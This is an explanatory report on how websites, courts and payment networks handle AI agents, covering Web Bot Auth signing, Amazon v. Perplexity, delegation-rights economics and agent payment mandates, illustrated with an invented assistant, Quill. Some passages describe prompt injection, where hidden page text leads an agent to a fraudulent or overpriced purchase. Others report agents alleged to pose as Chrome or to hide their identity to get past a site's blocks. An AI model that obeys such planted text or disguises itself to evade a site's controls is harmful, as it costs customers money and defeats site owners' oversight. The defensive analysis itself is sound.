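But the bookshop learns nothing about Quill's customers. Suppose one customer asks Quill for the price of a book, and a thief with someone else's bookshop password tells Quill to log in and order 200 copies. Quill signs both sets of requests with the same key, and both pass. Quill would also sign a request that hostile text on a web page had tricked it into making.

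Web Bot Auth therefore helps with only the first of South and colleagues' three conditions for authenticated delegation, that the visitor is an AI agent. Even then, a signature doesn't distinguish AI agents from search crawlers and link checkers, which can sign their requests the same way. The working group's charter excludes identifying the person behind an agent, and Meunier and Major leave authorization and delegation to other specifications. They also discourage tying a key to an individual, because sites could use the key to track that person.

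Even two signatures on one request don't establish delegation. In an example from the draft, a user's agent fetches a page through a browser on another company's server, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorized the browser to act for it.

### Who signs, and who checks

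OpenAI signs requests from Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, according to the security company Castle. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* introduced Cloudflare's "signed agents" category. Signed agents are directed by individual users, whereas the older category of verified bots was meant for bots directed by their owners. Plushcap's summary lists ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as early partners.

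Cloudflare has also worked with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents, to register those companies' keys in bulk. PPC Land reports that Vercel, Shopify and Visa have implemented the protocol. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Visa and Mastercard use it in their systems for purchases by agents.

Nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that is signed. Meunier and Major note that most web requests have no signature, but those requests include ordinary human browsing. Without a figure like Chrome's HTTPS share, no one can tell how far signing has spread among agents or whether pressure from gatekeepers has sped it up.

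Most of that pressure comes from Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains. Cloudflare introduced a one-click block for crawlers that collect material for AI companies in September 2024, and more than a million customers had turned it on by the following July, according to Khaleej Times' *How AI crawlers scrape the internet at large just changed*. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default if they had neither permission nor an agreement to pay. It also began asking the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow them.

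A year later, Cloudflare announced defaults for agents too. Cloudflare (2026) defines an agent as automated activity in real time on a person's behalf, which includes chatbots that fetch a page to answer a question. On new domains, Cloudflare now blocks agents and training crawlers by default from pages with advertisements, but still allows search crawlers. Owners can change these settings. The defaults took effect on September 15, 2026, as Lacsina reported that day in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*.

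This default applies to signed agents as well as unsigned ones. Lee and Becker give a commercial reason for it. An advertisement on a page suggests that the owner wanted a person to see the page, and an agent may keep that person away. Cloudflare's bot protection products block unverified bots by default. Verification once got a bot in by default, but now it only makes the bot eligible, and the site's settings for each type of bot determine whether it gets in.

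An agent gains less from identifying itself than a website gains from HTTPS. On new customers' pages with advertisements, Cloudflare blocks agents that sign their requests but admits those that pass for people. This gives operators a reason to hide their agents, unless Cloudflare can detect hidden agents or site owners choose to admit signed ones.

Large search companies have more bargaining power. Lee and Becker had warned that customers who blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, because these crawlers collect pages for both search and training. On the day the rule was due to take effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Site owners can now refuse training and still appear in search results. A new agent company would have more trouble getting favorable terms,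 because few site owners depend on it for visitors.

### Who decides which agents are acceptable

Critics fear that a few content delivery networks, such as Cloudflare, will control the register of acceptable agents. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepted that signatures solve a real problem but argued that the design benefits Cloudflare's business by making the company both arbiter and gateway. At the IETF meeting in November 2025, Daniel Gillmor worried that sites and bots would keep trying to outmaneuver each other anyway, and that the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

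Gillmor also gave an example of a bot with a good reason to stay anonymous. A consumer group such as Consumer Reports might check what prices a store shows to ordinary visitors. If its bot has to identify itself, the store can show it different prices or block it. Alissa Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity was a good guide to its behavior. John Levine compared the problem to spam, where systems for judging senders are still imperfect after three decades of development.

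An early *DRAFT Charter* for the working group warned against new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. Under the approved charter, the group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web.

Meunier replied at the meeting that Web Bot Auth was also meant to give bots fair access. Cloudflare has responded to the fear of centralization with an open format for registries, lists of the addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write a registry, and any site can import it. For example, a group of libraries could keep a list of research bots for its members to admit. Lee and Becker add that Cloudflare is making its own verification process more open and transparent.

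The reply is convincing about the protocol. The bookshop can check Quill's signature on its own server without involving Cloudflare, and Quill doesn't have to register anywhere first. However, many site owners will keep the default settings, which Cloudflare chooses, and Cloudflare also decides which bots to verify. Agent operators may therefore depend on Cloudflare much as certificate authorities depend on browser makers. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", but losing it by mistake would harm an honest operator just as much.

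Eric Rescorla, who helped found Let's Encrypt, objected at the meeting that identifying bots could harm anonymous browsing. He and Barnes propose an alternative in which a site learns that somebody has vetted the bot but not which bot it is. An organization called an anchor checks the bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and issues the operator a digital endorsement. The bot then uses a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof to show the site that it has a valid endorsement without revealing anything else. In return, it gets a credential for a limited number of requests.

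A store couldn't use this system to single out the consumer group's bot from others with the same anchor, but it also couldn't use it to block one abusive bot or find out which bot had done what. If registration is cheap, an operator can get several credentials and exceed the limit. The proposal doesn't remove the gatekeeper either, since Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large delivery network might act as an anchor. The IETF's July agenda (2026) gave both proposals equal time, several weeks before the group adopted the signing draft.

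### Agents in an ordinary user's browser

Web Bot Auth suits agents that run on a company's servers. Other agents run inside the user's browser, as an extension or a built-in assistant. Their requests come from the user's home IP address and use the user's logins, and the user and the agent may take turns clicking links in the same session.

Signing is awkward for such an agent. If Quill's operator included its private key in a browser extension, anyone who installed the extension could extract the key and sign other requests as Quill. The operator could keep the key on its server and sign each request there, but it would then learn which pages the agent visits. That reveals little new if Quill already sends those pages' contents to its servers, but someone who runs an open-source agent entirely on their own computer to keep their browsing private would lose some of that privacy. That person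 could publish a key on a personal domain instead, but sites could then use the key to track them, and no gatekeeper would have heard of the domain.

The site has a problem too, because people don't sign their requests either. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or hiding something. A site that refused all unsigned requests would lose nearly all its human visitors, so a site that wants to distrust unsigned agents by default needs some way to detect them. The working group's charter excludes work on detecting them.

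Detection software will make mistakes. Suppose a site gets 9,500 visits from people and 500 from unsigned agents in a day. If its software detects 90% of the agents but also mistakes 1% of the people for agents, it blocks 450 agents and 95 people. About one in six of the visitors it blocks is therefore human, and people with unusual browsers or privacy tools are probably the most likely to be blocked by mistake.

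Lee and Becker count Gemini or Claude controlling Chrome as an agent, but don't explain how Cloudflare recognizes one in a person's own browser. They acknowledge that as bot and human traffic blend together, their system of trust may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns whether a site may legally refuse an agent that its own customer sent.

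A site could instead ask the browser for proof that it is running on a genuine device. Four Google engineers proposed a system for this in 2023, called Web Environment Integrity, to help sites detect fake ad views, bots and cheating in games. When a site asked for a token, the browser would request one from an attester, such as Google's software on an Android phone. The attester would examine the device and return a signed token stating whether it was genuine. The site would check the signature and decide how to treat the visitor.

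The proposal caused an outcry that July. Mozilla opposed it, and the makers of the smaller browsers Brave and Vivaldi criticized it sharply. Opponents expected sites to turn away any browser or operating system that the attesters didn't approve, which would hurt Linux users and anyone trying to build a new browser. Many also suspected that sites would use it against ad blockers, although the engineers wrote that they didn't intend to interfere with extensions. The engineers suggested leaving the token out of a small share of visits, so that a site that refused everyone without one would lose some legitimate visitors. This would have helped only if Google had kept doing it despite objections from sites that wanted a dependable check.

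In November 2023 Google dropped the proposal, citing feedback, and said it would try a narrower version for web content embedded in Android apps. Apple had introduced a similar system, Private Access Tokens, in 2022 with much less protest. One likely reason is that Safari has far fewer users than Chrome, so sites could not have required Apple's tokens from everyone.

Web Bot Auth is much less intrusive because companies use it to identify their bots, and people's browsers don't have to prove anything. But if sites began to refuse unsigned agents, they would again have a reason to want proof from every browser. A token like Google's would not be enough, since an agent can operate a genuine copy of Chrome on a genuine phone. The browser would also have to report whether a person or an agent made each click, and Google would then be reporting on its rivals' agents as well as its own, Gemini.

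## Amazon v. Perplexity: may a site refuse an agent its customer sent?

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts at the customers' request but without Amazon's consent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled on whether Amazon could use the main US computer-crime law to keep the agent out.

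### What Comet did in customers' accounts

The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Comet, Perplexity's web browser. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of how the agent works. If a customer tells it to find printer paper on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Comet then follows the instructions on the customer's computer, using the customer's login, and can also start a purchase.

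These visits looked much like the customer's own. Amazon alleged that Comet posed as Google Chrome and got around the site's technical defenses, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Amazon demanded that the agent identify itself and that Perplexity keep it out of the store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon also argued that an honest User-Agent header would have let it block the Assistant. Perplexity could expect to lose access if its agent identified itself.

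Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies before trial) barring Perplexity from letting Comet users send the Assistant to the Amazon store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. Perplexity appealed and obtained a stay, which put the order on hold.

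### Who "accesses" the site

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, mainly to target hackers. Among other things, it makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A company that suffers a large enough loss can also sue. Amazon therefore had to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers and had no authorization to do so.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016, helped Amazon. Power ran a website that combined people's accounts on several social networks, and Facebook users had given it their logins. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its network address, but Power continued from other addresses. The court held that Power had broken the law despite the users' permission. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but has been thrown out of the bank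 for bringing a shotgun. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before the Amazon case.

At the appeal hearing on June 11, one of the three judges worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, since the statute long predates today's AI (Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*). On August 4 the court lifted it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main steps of the opinion:

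- The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one accessing Amazon.
- Perplexity didn't access Amazon either. The user did, from the user's own computer and with the Assistant's help.
- Courts should read an unclear criminal law in favor of the accused. Amazon's interpretation could have made criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

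The second step depends on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Power, by contrast, had itself connected to Facebook.

This is a reasonable way to read the word "access", but it makes the statute's reach depend on how the agent is built. Perplexity's servers determined the route through Amazon's store and received pictures of the customer's account, much as if they had opened the pages themselves. An agent company could now run its agent in the user's browser partly to stay outside the statute. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look more closely at what the makers of agents do for their users. At some level of involvement that nobody has yet defined, the maker would count as the one accessing the site.

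The California law also covers a person who causes access, which seems to describe Perplexity better. But the court reached the same result, again because it treated the user as the person responsible.

In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

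### Security, advertising and the customer's choice

Amazon has real security interests. A screenshot of an account page may show a customer's address and past orders, and the customer may not realize that Perplexity receives it. Amazon complained about both this transfer of sensitive data and Perplexity's failure to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Undisclosed agents also make Amazon's records less accurate. Its fraud detection relies partly on how customers normally behave, and an advertiser who pays for each click gets little from a click by software.

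Amazon also had a commercial reason to object. It sold about $56 billion of advertising in 2024, and a customer who leaves the search to an agent sees fewer ads. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputed this and said its concern was a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw.

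For customers, the dispute is about whether they may choose the tool they shop with. An agent can compare products without favoring the store's own suggestions, and if the store won't deal with a new company, sending an agent may be the company's only way to offer that service. The court gave these interests weight, finding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). Mozilla, a browser maker itself, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity.

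Amazon's security concerns are a better reason to require agents to identify themselves than to ban them completely. If Amazon knew that an agent was placing an order, it could ask the customer to confirm the order and exclude the visit from its advertising figures.

### What the ruling left open

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court considered two statutes, on the facts available before trial, and its decision binds only federal courts in its own circuit. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley lists agents that contact a site's servers directly, and agents that act more independently, among the unsettled cases. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

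An agent that runs on its maker's servers therefore has a weaker defense under the CFAA than one that runs in the user's browser, as Comet does. But it can sign its requests more easily, which makes it easier for a site to recognize.

The ruling also raises the question of whether Amazon could sue its customers, since the court considers them the ones accessing the site. A CFAA claim against them looks weak, because they have valid accounts and the Ninth Circuit held in *Power Ventures* that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the statute. But they could be liable for breach of contract. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as interfering with someone's property.

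The decision doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon soon blocked another one. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

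An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a service that sells a store's goods under its own name better than a tool that customers use in their existing account with the store.

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that server evidence contradicted. If that evidence showed Perplexity's servers contacting Amazon directly, it would undercut the main factual basis of the ruling.

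### An economic model of the dispute

Courts decide what existing law allows, but a legislature or regulator could give agents a right of access on certain conditions. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), dated a month before the ruling, studies that option. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated agent use the account. The agent acts in the user's name and may do only what the user could already do by hand, and the user can withdraw permission at any time.

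Their model has three parties:

| Party | What it invests in | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | Setting up tasks, stating preferences, checking the agent | Whether the agent has permission, and for what |
| Agent company | Making the agent work well and safely on this site | How the agent behaves |
| Platform, such as Amazon | Servers, logins, fraud prevention | Whether agents may enter, unless a rule limits this |

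All three invest first and bargain over the benefits afterward. This exposes the agent company to what economists call the hold-up problem. Once the company has spent money adapting its agent to Amazon's store, Amazon can threaten to block the agent and demand most of the profit. The company expects this, so it invests less from the start.

Each party's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join together, a standard method called the Shapley value. For the agent company this gives

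share = (2*V* + *D* + *A* − 2*M*) / 6,

where *V* is the net benefit when all three cooperate. The other letters stand for what two parties can achieve without the third: *D* for the user and agent company, *A* for the agent company and platform, and *M* for the user and platform. A platform that may refuse any agent can reduce *D* to zero. If the user has a protected right to an agent and *D* is, say, 6, the user and the agent company each gain 1 and the platform loses 2.

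Under an unconditional right, the agent company spends too little on preventing fraud, privacy leaks and overloaded servers, because it bears only a third of the resulting reduction in *V*.

Zhang and Xu therefore propose "certified delegation", under which a platform may refuse an agent unless the agent's expected harm is below a published limit. In practice, the agent company would have to show that the agent has the user's explicit permission, stops when the user withdraws it, keeps logs, respects limits on the number of requests and collects only the data it needs. The platform could no longer refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still suspend it for a documented violation. Unlike a certificate authority that browsers reject, the company could appeal.

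The table shows the results for one set of assumed values, in arbitrary units. The published totals don't quite match the paper's formulas, so the last column gives totals recalculated from the published investments, excluding the cost of certification.

| Rule | Agent company's investment | Total benefit, published | Total benefit, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform may refuse any agent | 1.01 | 8.78 | 8.56 |
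| User may choose any agent | 1.08 | 8.99 | 8.76 |
| Platform must accept certified agents | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.57 |
| Theoretical best | 1.89 | 10.90 | 10.85 |

Certification does best either way, provided it costs less than about 0.8 units. Most of the gain comes from greater investment in agents, and very little from reduced harm. The limit also has to be well chosen, because certification beat both other rules over only about 17% of the range Zhang and Xu tried. If the limit is too strict, agent companies don't bother to qualify, and if it is too loose, it does little to reduce harm.

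Even at the best limit, the agent company wouldn't qualify voluntarily, because by the paper's formulas, raising its investment from 1.01 to 1.96 would cost it about 1.7 units and bring in about 1.4. Zhang and Xu acknowledge the problem and suggest subsidies or lower access fees.

None of these numbers measures the real dispute, because Zhang and Xu chose the model's values to illustrate the mechanism, even in a version modeled on Amazon and Perplexity. The model has one platform and one agent company, so it can't show whether competition from other stores would make Amazon more welcoming to agents. It also doesn't distinguish between investing in a more capable agent and investing in a safer one, although a company could easily do the first and neglect the second. Certification was the best rule in 13 of 14 variations, but the paper still contains a reminder to check the list of variations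 against the simulation code before submission.

The model also leaves open who should issue certificates. Platforms know their systems best but may want to exclude competitors, while governments may be too slow to keep up with new agents. Zhang and Xu favor independent auditors under public supervision where the platform competes with the agents, as Amazon does.

### What a site can still require

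US law doesn't give a customer's agent a right to access a site, so sites in the Ninth Circuit can still set conditions on that access. But if an agent works as Comet does, sites can't count on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to enforce those conditions against the agent's maker, so they have to rely more on contracts and technical checks.

A store's terms could allow agents only if they identify themselves and present proof of what the customer has authorized. But the terms bind the customer, and suspending the customer's account punishes someone whose business the store wants. To sue an agent company with which it has no contract, the store would need a claim other than breach of contract, such as that the company induced customers to break their agreements.

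The store can use technical checks to limit what agents do without going to court. It could offer agents a separate login that lets them search and fill a basket but requires the customer to approve each payment personally, and then try to block agents that use the ordinary login. Agent companies will have reason to use the separate login if it works better than the ordinary website, or if the store gets good at detecting agents that avoid it.

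## Payment networks and purchases by agents

An agent that reaches a store's checkout often pays by card, so Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks can set conditions that a single store can't. They have used this power before, to replace the magnetic stripe with the chip.

### How network rules reach every shop

A card payment involves a cardholder, a merchant, their banks, and a network. The cardholder's bank, called the issuer, provides the card, and the merchant's bank, called the acquirer, collects the money. When a customer buys a book, the shop sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, the network passes them to the issuer, and the issuer approves or declines the payment within seconds.

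The network mainly has contracts with the banks. Acquirers' contracts then require merchants to follow the network's rules, so a new rule can apply to millions of shops without a law being passed. The rules also determine who pays when something goes wrong. If a cardholder disputes a payment, the issuer can reverse it through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the acquirer. The acquirer then usually takes it from the merchant.

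### The chip-card liability shift

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip calculates a new code for each payment, which makes copied data nearly useless in a shop with a chip reader.

The chip protects a payment only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. American issuers usually bore the losses from counterfeit cards, so merchants had little reason to buy new terminals. In 2015 only 2% of in-person card payments in the United States used a chip, compared with 97% in Europe, according to the Federal Reserve.

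In October 2015 the networks introduced a liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of fraud to the party that has not adopted a security measure:

| Customer's real card | Shop's terminal | Who pays for a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Any | Issuer |
| Chip | Doesn't read chips | Merchant, through its acquirer |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer |

The payment networks still let merchants with old terminals take cards. A café that rarely saw a counterfeit card could keep its old terminal and accept the risk, while an electronics store had good reason to upgrade quickly.

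Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015. The number passed 2 million, or 44% of storefronts, by March 2017 (Visa (2017)), and reached 3.7 million, or 80%, by June 2019 (Visa (2019)). Fuel pumps took longer. The networks originally gave stations until October 2017 because replacing the card readers in pumps was expensive and sometimes meant replacing the whole pump. They postponed that date to October 2020, and then to April 2021 because of the pandemic.

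Visa reported that counterfeit fraud in March 2019 was 87% lower than in September 2015 at merchants that had upgraded, and 62% lower across all US merchants. These figures don't separate the effect of the liability shift from that of upgrades merchants would have made anyway, but the timing and the gap between the two declines fit the rule's purpose.

Criminals also moved to online purchases, where a shop can't read the chip. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* found that in-person card fraud fell between 2015 and 2016 while remote fraud rose. Another set of figures from the Federal Reserve (2018) gives the rates:

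| Fraud per $100 of payments | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 12.2 cents | 9.3 cents |
| Remote | 15.5 cents | 18.7 cents |

Because these are rates, growth in online shopping alone can't explain the increase. Britain had a similar experience after it adopted chip cards. By 2017, purchases without the physical card accounted for £409 million of its £566 million in card fraud, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2019), and total card fraud was 55% higher than in 2010.

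### What Visa, Mastercard, Google and EMVCo have designed

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognize agents that Visa has approved. An agent's developer registers with Visa, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests using an extended form of Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen explain that each signature includes a label marking the request as browsing or paying, and a single-use value that stops a thief from replaying the signature. The agent can also send payment details and data showing whether the customer already has an account with the shop, according to VentureBeat.

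Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking the agent's signature as the merchant's main task. A valid signature shows that a Visa-approved agent made the request. *From bot to buyer* (Forestell, 2025) says it also confirms that the agent has a specific shopping mission. But an agent's signed label of its purpose is weaker evidence than a record signed by the customer, because a manipulated agent can also sign a label.

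Mastercard's Agent Pay puts more of the proof into the payment itself. Mastercard registers each agent and lets it pay with an "agentic token", a substitute for the card number that is tied to the agent, so Mastercard and the banks can tell that a registered agent started the payment. Fourez's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (2025) explains that the agent can type a one-time version of the token into a shop's ordinary card fields, so the shop doesn't have to change its checkout. The shop can also choose to receive data on the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts.

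Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) centers on the mandate, a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or do, and within what limits. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

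AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent hostile text from manipulating an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code, not a language model, has to check each mandate, and the user has to approve it on a "trusted surface" that the agent can't control, such as a wallet app or a separate screen.

Mastercard is developing a similar record, Verifiable Intent, which is aligned with AP2 (The Paypers). It is a draft, version 0.1 (Mastercard, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*). Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent let an agent reveal only the parts of a record that a particular company needs.

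EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is working on permissions that cover more than one purchase. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* lists EMVCo's owners as American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the agent spends $70 at each of four shops, a fifth $70 purchase breaks the limit, but the fifth shop cannot know about the earlier purchases. Under the draft framework that EMVCo (2026) published on September 1, a shared service would record the customer's permission and keep it up to date, and authorized companies could consult it before, during and after a payment.

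| Design | What it can prove | Who can check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approved the agent that signed this request | Shop or its delivery network | In use; optional for shops |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A registered agent made this payment | Mastercard and the banks; the shop if it checks signatures | In use; optional for shops |
| Verifiable Intent | The purchase was within what the customer approved | Shop and payment companies | Draft |
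| AP2 mandates | The purchase was within what the customer approved | Shop and payment companies | Published; applies only if both sides support it |
| EMVCo Intent Services | The customer's permission still covers this purchase | Authorized payment companies | Draft; nobody has to use it |

UCP is a common format in which shops and agents exchange orders. According to its documentation, AP2 mandates become active only when both the shop and the agent's platform declare that they support them.

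On September 10, 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International announced a joint framework called Know Your Agent, with shared requirements for certifying agents, according to Forkast News. If it works, developers may not need separate approval from each network. It would also give the three companies more say over which agents can shop.

### Running shoes for at most $120 by Friday

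Suppose a customer asks Quill, the invented shopping assistant, to buy size 9 running shoes for at most $120 by Friday, December 11, 2026. The customer doesn't want to approve the final order. Under AP2, Quill looks for suitable shoes and drafts two mandates with limits instead of a fixed order:

| Limit | What the mandate contains | Which mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One pair of Heron 2 or Plover 5 shoes, size 9, each with a product code | Checkout |
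| Shop | stride.example or fleet.example | Both |
| Price | No more than 12,000 US cents in total | Payment |
| Deadline | Expires at the end of Friday | Both |
| Agent | Quill's public key | Both |
| Link | The fingerprint of the checkout mandate | Payment |

The purchase then works as follows:

1. **Approval.** The customer's wallet app displays the limits. The customer confirms with a fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates.
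2. **Order.** On Wednesday Quill finds the Heron 2 for $115 at stride.example. The shop sends Quill a signed copy of the order.
3. **Agent's signature.** Quill adds two final mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a fingerprint of the shop's signed order, so nobody can attach them to a different one.
4. **Wallet's check.** The wallet company checks the signatures, the shop, the price and the expiry date. If all are in order, it releases a payment token.
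5. **Shop's check.** The shop checks that the mandate permits this product, quantity and shop, and that the order hasn't changed.
6. **Payment.** The shop's payment processor checks that the token is for this order, and then sends the payment through the card network. The issuer decides whether to approve it.
7. **Receipts.** The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which become evidence if there is a dispute.

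The shop doesn't need to see the $120 limit, which is useful because a shop that knew the limit could raise its price to match. But AP2 allows a shop to act as its own payment processor, and the processor receives the payment mandate.

Some details could still cause trouble. The documentation defines the price limit in whole cents, but one of its examples uses "100.50". A program that read a limit of 12,000 cents ($120) as $12,000 would approve almost any shoe. AP2 also has no standard limit for the delivery date. If the customer wanted the shoes to arrive by Friday, Quill could order them on Friday evening and still pass every check.

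#### The wrong size

If Quill puts size 8 in the basket, the shop must refuse the order because the product code for that size isn't on the list. But if Quill misunderstood the customer and wrote the code for size 8 into the mandate, the customer may approve it without noticing, especially if the screen shows only the product's name. In AP2's sample mandate, the size appears in the product code but not in the title. Once the customer approved the wrong size, every later check would pass, and the signed record would support the shop. The customer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

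If Quill ordered size 9 and the shop sent size 8, the customer has the same complaint as they would with any other order. The mandate and the receipt make it easier to prove.

#### A price of $135

If the shoes cost $115 but delivery brings the total to $135, the payment is over the limit and the wallet company must refuse to release a token. Quill can look elsewhere or ask the customer to approve the higher price.

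This protection disappears if the shop doesn't support mandates. AP2 then lets the agent use an ordinary checkout, where a customer who is present can approve the purchase directly. But an agent that already has the customer's ordinary card number could enter it and pay $135.

A spending limit on the card itself would work without any help from the shop. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents with limits on spending and on which retailers it works at. With a $120 limit, the bank's side could decline a payment above that amount. It could not catch an order for the wrong size, because a card payment doesn't normally include the product code.

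#### A malicious page

Suppose a product page contains hidden instructions to buy a $119 gift card from a different shop. Neither the product nor the shop is in the mandates, so Quill's purchase fails. If Quill instead follows hidden instructions to pay $119 for shoes that cost $95 at the other permitted shop, the purchase goes through because it is within the limits. The mandate caps the damage at $24 here, but doesn't ensure that Quill makes a good choice.

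Hidden text is more dangerous before the customer signs, because it could lead Quill to include a fraudulent shop in the list. The trusted surface prevents Quill from signing for the customer, but a customer who approved the list without reading it would still authorize the fraud.

A manipulated agent might also try to use one mandate twice. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from presenting a second order unless it has received a rejection of the first. The ordinary code that guards Quill's key should enforce this. If that code fails, the payment companies may reject the second order, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If they accept it, the customer could end up with two pairs of shoes and a bill of up to $240.

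#### Whose signature it is

AP2 also lets the agent's maker approve mandates with its own key after the customer agrees in the maker's app. This is simpler because the customer needs no separate digital credential, but the signature then proves only that Quill's maker vouches for the customer's consent. The shop must decide whether to trust that company, much as a browser decides whether to trust a certificate authority. A small agent company that few shops know would be at a disadvantage.

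### Who pays for a disputed purchase

Existing rules protect customers from fraud by a stranger better than from a mistake by an agent they chose. US law generally limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But a purchase doesn't count as unauthorized if the cardholder gave the buyer authority to use the card. Legislators wrote these rules for people who lend a card to someone, and it isn't clear how they apply to software that exceeds its instructions.

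| What happened | Who probably pays today |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card number through an agent | The merchant, as for most online fraud |
| The shop sends a different size from the one ordered | The merchant |
| An agent with the customer's card number pays $135 instead of $120 | Unsettled |
| An agent buys the wrong size, which the customer had approved in a mandate | The customer, unless the shop takes the shoes back |

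The third case is difficult because both the customer and the shop have a reasonable argument. The customer never agreed to $135, but gave Quill the card. The shop delivered exactly what Quill ordered and may not have known that an agent was involved. Quill's maker may be the most responsible, but it isn't part of the ordinary chargeback process, which moves money between the banks and the merchant.

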